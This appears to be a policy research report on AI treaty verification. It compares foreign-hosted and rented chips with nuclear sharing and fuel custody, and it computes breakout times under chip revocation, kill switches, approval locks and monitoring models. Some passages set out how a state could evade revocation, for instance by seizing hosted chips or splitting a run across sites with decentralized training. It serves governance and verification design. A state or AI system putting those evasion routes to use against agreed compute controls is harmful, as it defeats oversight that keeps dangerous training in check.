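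Custody was much weaker when the system was new. In 1960 a committee of the US Congress found that the control procedures often existed only in theory. Some allies could have launched weapons without American permission, especially weapons on aircraft kept ready for immediate takeoff. President Kennedy paused further deployments, and the United States began fitting locks in 1962. Even these may have done little to restrict access for years. Kristensen and colleagues cite a claim by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that the unlock code for missiles in the United States was eight zeros until 1977. This is weaker evidence about the bombs in Europe, but it shows how a lock can be installed and still fail to restrict anyone.

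The NPT's first two articles forbid nuclear states to transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone else, and forbid other states to receive them. American and Soviet negotiators drafted these articles together in the 1960s. The Soviet Union wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and accepted NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements once Washington promised never to give up its veto over a launch. According to Hayashi (2021), *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited*, the understanding was that stationing American bombs in allied countries transferred neither ownership nor control.

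Many countries still reject that reading and regard stationing bombs abroad and training local pilots to use them as a transfer, as Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* explains. NATO members reply that a transfer also requires the host to gain control of the weapons. Colangelo (2025) sides with NATO but points out that the same reasoning would make Russia's recent actions in Belarus legal, where Russia says it has stationed nuclear weapons under a similar arrangement. An analyst who leaves American-run data centers out of the UAE's total because the United States controls them would also have to leave Chinese-run data centers out of their hosts' totals if Beijing's control were equally strong.

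The locks haven't removed all doubt about custody. An estimated 20 to 30 of the bombs are at Incirlik in Turkey, and in 2019 the Pentagon reportedly reviewed plans to remove them because of security concerns. So even the government that holds the codes seems to think that keeping bombs in an unreliable country is a risk worth eliminating.

### AI proposals that use foreign control deliberately

The nuclear cases mostly arose by accident or from older alliances. Some AI researchers would create foreign control on purpose, so that no party to an agreement could break out alone. In notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest three ways to make leaving harder:

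- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips.
- Every new AI chip could contain a lock that needs regular approval from several parties. If a country withdrew, the others would stop approving.
- Parties could put key infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

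None of these is in the draft's binding text, which sticks to what Scher and colleagues call minimal deterrence. A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, destroy every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents or move it abroad to a place that the treaty's executive council approves. A state that followed this rule would have no large clusters left when it became free to use them. But a state that wanted the banned system could refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that withdrawal is hard to police and give the example of North Korea, which left the NPT and built bombs despite sanctions.

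If Beijing had its own switch, it would no longer have to guess whether Washington would cut off a partner in time. A lock that needs regular approval has an advantage over a kill switch because it stops the chip when no approval arrives, so the cheating state can't keep the chip running by blocking the signal.

The time between approvals then limits how much computing a state can do before its chips stop. Suppose a state has 2 million H100-equivalents and starts a banned run just after a renewal. With approvals every 30 days, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, five times the usual run of 10²⁷. With daily approvals, it could perform only 1.7 × 10²⁶.

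A capable government that owns AI chips can currently defeat any lock placed on them. Finke describes schemes in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but he assumes in his analysis that nobody can halt another country's development this way. In that case, he argues, a great power's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation.

Governments might also reject the locks, because a rival could withhold approval during a trade dispute, or a hacker could use the kill switch to shut down hospitals and banks along with the training clusters. These objections are weaker for clusters used only to train large models, since few other services would depend on them from hour to hour.

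The slowdown scenario Plan A proposes putting chips in third countries, which needs no new technology. Russia's storage of Iran's fuel is a partial precedent, but Russia already had thousands of warheads, so storing a little of that fuel did not add to its own nuclear capability. A small country that confiscated 1 million H100-equivalents could finish the usual run in 12 days once it had the machines working. Destroying the chips when an agreement breaks down would prevent the host from gaining this capability, so a treaty that places chips in third countries should probably require destruction and rule out confiscation.

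### Where chips differ from fuel and warheads

The Iran deal's test for locally made fuel would work fairly well for hosted chips. A technical group could ask whether the host could readily run a data center without the operator, rather than who owned it. A data center with standard Nvidia servers and trained local engineers would count in full, while one full of a hyperscaler's custom servers might count for little. The group should publish each decision and could review it after a fixed period, as under the Joint Commission's 120-day limit.

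The NATO test is harder to meet. The bombs at Incirlik have American guards and a lock inside each weapon. A chip in Abu Dhabi may have neither, since operators normally lock the servers' software, not the processor. Hosted chips in 2026 therefore resemble the weapons that the congressional committee examined in 1960, when control depended on procedures that an ally could ignore. Leaving these chips out of the host's total because of American custody would mean assuming a protection they may lack.

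Chips are also reusable. The Tehran reactor turned each small lot of uranium into radioactive fuel before the next one arrived, so Iran never built up a large usable stock. Chips that arrive in small lots do accumulate, because each one works for years. A state that takes over a cluster can train one model after another on it, but it can use each warhead it takes over only once.

Once Russia has collected the used fuel from Bushehr, Iran no longer has the plutonium in it. Ukraine likewise lost its chance to take over the warheads on its territory when the last one left. A finished model can be copied, so if an American company recovers its data center after a banned training run, the host may still have the weights on a few hard drives. Control over the chips therefore has to work before the run ends.

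The Gulf host with 250,000 H100-equivalents would need 77 to 107 days if it could restart the machines in one or two months. That would leave much less time for diplomacy than there was in the dispute over Ukraine's warheads, which lasted about two years from early 1992. Negotiators in that dispute had six months even by the shortest estimate.

Rented compute has no close nuclear equivalent. Iran could not use the fuel stored in Russia until a batch reached Iran, and no country can fire a warhead that another country keeps locked in its own vault. By contrast, a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without moving them. The nuclear cases offer some support for leaving out hosted chips when the controls on them are strong, but not for leaving out chips that a state rents abroad.

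## Calculating breakout time when some of the compute can be revoked

A rented chip that stops after two weeks has still done two weeks of work. The territorial, strict and usage counts leave out such partial work or overstate it, because each one either includes a chip for the whole run or excludes it. An analyst can instead credit each group of chips with the days it would work before somebody stopped it. The calculation here is new, and its inputs are assumptions.

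### A revocation lag for each block of chips

The analyst first sorts the state's chips into blocks that would stop on the same day. Each block works at full speed from day zero until its revocation lag ends, and then never works for that state again. In a breakout that lasts T days, a block of N chips with a lag of L days does as much work as N × L/T chips that run throughout. If L is longer than T, the block counts in full. The breakout time is the T at which the blocks have done all the work between them:

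work needed = N₁ × min(L₁, T) + N₂ × min(L₂, T) + …

min(L, T) is the smaller of L and T. In practice, the analyst subtracts the work each block does before its cut-off and divides the remainder by the number of chips still running.

The example state owns 100,000 chips, hosts 200,000 and rents 300,000. Each block could fit on one large campus, since Epoch AI lists the largest single site as having 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to an H100's 16-bit speed, and achieves 40 percent of it. The earlier examples assumed a higher effective speed, so the same fleet takes about two and a half times as long here.

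Training the prohibited system takes 10²⁷ operations, about twice as many as xAI used for Grok 4, the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI. One chip does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run takes 28.9 million chip-days.

| Chips that work, and for how long | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Owned chips only | 289 days |
| Owned and hosted chips to the end | 96 days |
| All three blocks to the end | 48 days |
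| Rented chips stop on day 14, the others run to the end | 82 days |
| Rented chips stop on day 14 and hosted chips on day 60 | 127 days |

In the last row, the rented chips do 4.2 million chip-days of work before they stop, and the hosted chips do 12 million. The 100,000 owned chips do the remaining 12.7 million, which takes them 127 days from the start. The rented chips are half of the fleet but do only 15 percent of the work. They are equivalent to 33,000 chips running for the whole breakout, or 11 percent of their actual number. The hosted chips are equivalent to 94,000, or 47 percent.

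The 14-day cutoff for the rented chips lies between the fast and middle estimates of the revocation lag, which are 6 and 35 days. If the hosted chips still stop on day 60, the state would need 151 days to reach breakout with a lag of 6 days, and 64 days with a lag of 35.

The later date for the hosted chips assumes that the state can delay a lockout for a while, for example by cutting the site's outside links. If the operator locked the hosted chips on day 14 as well and the state never got them running again, the run would take 219 days. A restart would help a prepared host much more than an unprepared one:

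| Hosted chips after a lockout on day 14 | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Restart after 30 days | 102 days |
| Restart after 60 days | 122 days |
| Restart after 180 days | 202 days |
| Never restart | 219 days |

A host that needed six months for this run would gain only 17 days from the chips it seized, though it would have them for the next run.

### How efficiently the chips run

The 40 percent figure matters more here than in an ordinary estimate. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that developers have reached 40 to 70 percent of peak speed in frontier training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives much lower figures for the model's main training run, which reached 21 percent when running steadily and averaged 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts.

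At the other end, *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for "sovereign AI", gives figures that imply its larger model trained at about 65 percent of peak. That run took less than a thousandth of the operations in the example, so it is weak evidence about a run on 600,000 chips.

| Share of peak speed | No cut-offs | Cut-offs on days 14 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 percent | 30 days | 45 days |
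| 40 percent | 48 days | 127 days |
| 30 percent | 64 days | 224 days |
| 18 percent | 107 days | 481 days |

Without cut-offs, the slowest case takes 3.6 times as long as the fastest. With cut-offs, it takes almost 11 times as long, because a slow run loses most of its chips before it has done much work, while a fast run finishes before the hosted chips stop. An efficiency estimate that is off by a factor of two can therefore make the estimated breakout time on revocable chips wrong by more than a factor of three.

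### Smaller and larger runs

If the prohibited system needs only 10²⁶ operations, the three blocks together finish the training run in about 5 days. A cut-off on day 14 would come too late to affect it, so the analyst should count every rented and hosted chip in full.

| Operations needed | Breakout time | Share of rented chips that counts | Share of hosted chips that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 4.8 days | 100% | 100% |
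| 5 × 10²⁶ | 34 days | 41% | 100% |
| 10²⁷ | 127 days | 11% | 47% |
| 10²⁸ | 2,731 days | 0.5% | 2% |

No fixed percentage would be right for all of these runs. If an analyst applied the discounts for 10²⁷ operations to the other runs, the estimate for 10²⁶ would be 13 days, more than twice the correct figure. A rival relying on it might respond after the state had finished. The estimate for 10²⁸ would be 1,273 days, less than half the correct figure.

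The last row is theoretical, because no government would wait seven and a half years for one training run. Epoch AI thinks frontier training runs could stop getting longer around 2027, partly because a developer that waits can use better algorithms and cheaper chips. For the same reason, the 289 days for owned chips alone also seems long. A state with only those chips might do better to spend the first few months on research and then train a more efficient model.

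Better algorithms have an unusually large effect on breakout time when chips are revocable. If they halve the operations needed for the prohibited system, the breakout time falls from 127 days to 34. Analysts whose estimates rely on revocation should therefore state the run size they assume and recalculate when algorithms improve.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of compute below which a policy stops working. For a 14-day cut-off in the example, that point is 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, because the state can finish any smaller run before it loses any chips. If the hosted chips are cut off on day 60, it is 7.7 × 10²⁶.

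Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that are already under a treaty's control. They argue that smaller runs make enforcement more expensive but don't make it fail, because inspectors monitor every chip continuously and can shut down a whole facility as a last resort. This is plausible for data centers with inspectors inside, but commercial rentals have none, and a supplier that needs two weeks to act can't stop a five-day run. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

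### Chances of revocation and seizure

The example so far assumes the cut-off dates are known. In a real crisis, the supplier might act too late, and the state might keep the hosted chips by force. Nobody has measured how likely either is, so an estimate has to use wide ranges.

Suppose there is a 50 to 90 percent chance that the supplier cuts off the rented chips on day 14, and that otherwise it does nothing until the run is over. If it cuts them off, suppose there is a 30 to 70 percent chance that the state keeps the hosted chips running without a break, by seizing them if necessary. Otherwise the hosted chips stop on day 60.

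| Outcome | Breakout time | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier acts too late | 48 days | 10–50% |
| The rented chips stop and the state keeps the hosted ones | 82 days | 15–63% |
| The rented chips stop, then the hosted ones | 127 days | 15–63% |

The average breakout time is 88 days with the middle values, and between 72 and 107 days across the full ranges. For a rival, the worst case is 48 days whichever values it uses, because even at the optimistic end there is a one in ten chance that the supplier doesn't act in time.

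With the middle values, there is a 30 percent chance that the state finishes on day 48. A rival that needs 75 days to detect a violation and respond would then be 27 days too late. Planning for the average breakout time would miss this risk, because the average is 13 days longer than the rival needs. The chance of a 127-day run doesn't make up for it, since the rival gains little from 52 spare days. The state can also choose when to start, and would probably pick a week when Washington was busy with another crisis, so a timely cut-off may be less likely than on an ordinary day.

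The average is better than the worst case for judging policies. If the United States improved its procedures enough to raise the chance of a timely cut-off from 50 to 90 percent, the average would rise from 77 to 99 days, assuming even odds that the state keeps the hosted chips. The worst case would still be 48 days, so a government that looked only at it would see no benefit from the reform. The chance that the state finishes before a response is ready would be more useful to both governments than either number. In this example, the reform would reduce that chance from 50 to 10 percent.

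An analyst who multiplies each block of chips by the chance that it stays available, then calculates breakout time from the total, will usually get a time that is too short. Suppose a state has an even chance of using all 600,000 chips throughout and of losing everything but its 100,000 owned chips on the first day. Breakout would take 83 days with the average of 350,000 chips, but the average of the two breakout times is 169 days. The average time is longer because losing chips adds far more time than gaining the same number saves.

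The two chances also affect each other. A state that loses its rented chips on day 14 knows that the supplier has discovered the run and that it will probably lose its hosted chips next. It would then have a strong reason to seize the hosted chips immediately, even if it had planned to avoid an open confrontation.

### Splitting the run and moving it

The formula assumes that all three blocks can work on one model without losing speed, even if they are in different countries. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* modeled a training run spread over 23 American sites and found that exchanging data between them would add at most 5 percent to the training time. In the example, that would be at most about two and a half days on top of 48.

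But the result depends on a dedicated fiber network 4,800 kilometers long, with about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. An ordinary company internet connection could handle only a model with about 560 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI's design is for a much larger model than a run of 10²⁷ operations would need, so a state could manage with less capacity, but it still could not lay private cables from its own territory to data centers in Malaysia or Texas without attracting attention.

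A state could instead use training methods in which each site trains independently for many steps and the sites only occasionally combine their results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes a test of one such method, Decoupled DiLoCo. Researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training and matched the quality of training on a single site. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is technically feasible even at frontier scale, and regards low bandwidth as a bigger obstacle than mixed hardware, unreliable participants or lack of trust.

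These methods would also reduce the damage from revocation. If a data center drops out, the run loses only what that site has done since the sites last combined their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which examines what these methods mean for regulation, finds that they work when contributors join and leave during the run. With ordinary methods, the state could continue from its last saved copy of the model but would have to reorganize the job for the remaining chips, which might take days. If it saved nothing from the rented chips but kept the hosted ones, it would need 96 days instead of 82.

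A state that couldn't link its blocks at all could still run the job on one block at a time and carry the weights between them. It would start on the 300,000 rented chips, move to the hosted chips on day 14 and finish on its own chips after day 60. The job would take 215 days, compared with 127 if the state could use the blocks together.

The example state's rented chips could also be spread across 60 clusters of 5,000 chips, with different operators, some of whom would react sooner than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could combine many separate clusters of this size, each needing only about 6 megawatts. The formula still works when the lags differ, because only the average lag matters as long as every cluster stops before the run ends. If the cut-offs were spread evenly from day 7 to day 35, the average lag would be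 21 days and the state would need 75 days with its hosted chips still running.

### Chips for using the model

The state also needs chips to run the finished model. In the 127-day case, the example state would finish with 100,000 of its original 600,000 chips still working. It could run one-sixth as many copies of the model as on the full fleet, and any further research would have to use the same chips.

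The formula also assumes that the state puts every chip into the run from the first day, which developers don't do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that one very large run would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which an analyst it quotes calls irresponsible. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44 percent of its compute to run models for customers. If the example state kept the same share for existing services, its breakout time with no cut-offs would rise from 48 days to 86.

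A government in a hurry could suspend those services, but the operators would notice thousands of customers losing access at once. It could instead keep the services going to hide the run and accept the delay. This choice would therefore affect both the number of chips and the revocation lag.

### Counting a chip once in each scenario

An American company runs the 200,000 chips hosted in the example state, so they would also help the United States in a breakout of its own. If the United States had 2 million chips at home, it would need 14.5 days to perform 10²⁷ operations with those alone and 13.2 days with the hosted chips added. The hosted chips reduce the host's time from 289 days to 96.

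Both estimates can include the chips because the estimates describe different events. In one, the host denies the operator access to the machines, and in the other, the operator keeps them running for Washington. Adding the two countries' capacities to get the total they could use together would count 200,000 chips twice.

The chips need a different lag for each country, because the host loses them when the operator or Washington shuts them down, while the United States loses them when the host seizes them or cuts the power. If the host took the chips on day 5 of an American breakout, the United States would finish in 14 days, less than a day later than if it had kept them. Mistakes about hosted chips therefore affect the host's estimate much more than the American one.

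Double counting is easiest when an analyst combines datasets that classify the same chips differently. American companies run nearly half, by value, of the foreign projects in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, and a table of chips by location counts those projects under their host countries. Adding the American-run projects to the US total without subtracting them from the hosts' totals would inflate the estimate of the world's compute.

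Counts of compute by owner and by user can overlap too. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, for example, but Anthropic uses it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a dataset that Epoch AI published in September 2026 on the compute that five leading developers use, which is separate from its dataset of who owns AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, most of it on chips that other companies owned. An analyst can use the ownership data to find out who could revoke access and the usage data to find out who would lose it, but should not add the two together.

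Some chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Nobody can estimate a chip's revocation lag without knowing who runs it. If such chips were found on a state's territory, a cautious rival would have to treat them as owned compute.

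### A follower's compute and the monitoring an agreement needs

Whether an agreement looks enforceable can depend on which compute is counted. In Gan's model, a leading country pauses AI development while a follower six months behind secretly continues. The follower advances through its own research, which depends on compute, and by learning from the leader, which helps less as the gap closes. In the main example, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader and takes 12.0 months to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader takes 4.4 months.

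Gan measures monitoring as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret advance. Each country weighs the benefit of cheating against the chance of discovery before it catches up. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the monitoring needed is 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months. That is 0.032 discoveries a month for the follower in the main example and 0.086, or about 2.7 times as much, for the follower with equal compute.

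Neither government will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At the cost Gan assumes, this limits them to 0.056 discoveries a month, which is enough only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months. An agreement with a follower that had equal compute could therefore never start unless monitoring cost about half what Gan assumes.

The 4.4-month case changes more than the follower's compute, because it also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Any learning would make it faster still. Gan gives a formula for other compute shares on the same assumption, so it can show what the three counts of the example state's chips would mean. Suppose the leader has 600,000 chips:

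| Chips counted for the follower | Time to catch up | Discoveries needed per month | Affordable at Gan's assumed cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600,000 | 4.4 months | 0.086 | No |
| Owned and hosted, 300,000 | 6.0 months | 0.064 | No |
| Owned only, 100,000 | 9.4 months | 0.041 | Yes |

With the same state and payoffs, an agreement is worth signing if the foreign-controlled chips don't count and unworkable if they do. The times differ less than in the breakout formula because Gan assumes a country needs four times as much compute to double its research speed.

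In Gan's model, the amount of monitoring needed also depends heavily on the standard of safety. Just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive on average would deter it in theory, but inspectors would catch only 32 percent of attempts in time, and the other 68 percent would succeed. A government that wanted no more than a 10 percent chance of a successful breakout would need six times as much monitoring, far more than either side would pay for in the example.

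Renting could also shorten the life of an agreement. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months during the pause, in which case cooperation stays worthwhile for 18.9 months. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation stays worthwhile for only 10.9 months. A follower might reach the faster rate by leasing chips abroad.

These figures all depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, and on the assumption that catching up with the leader is decisive. In the main example, catching up does not decide the longer race, because the leader resumes development when the 36-month pause ends and reaches the most advanced systems first, in month 39.6, even if it never responds to the cheating. The extra monitoring is necessary only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it in a war before the leader caught up.
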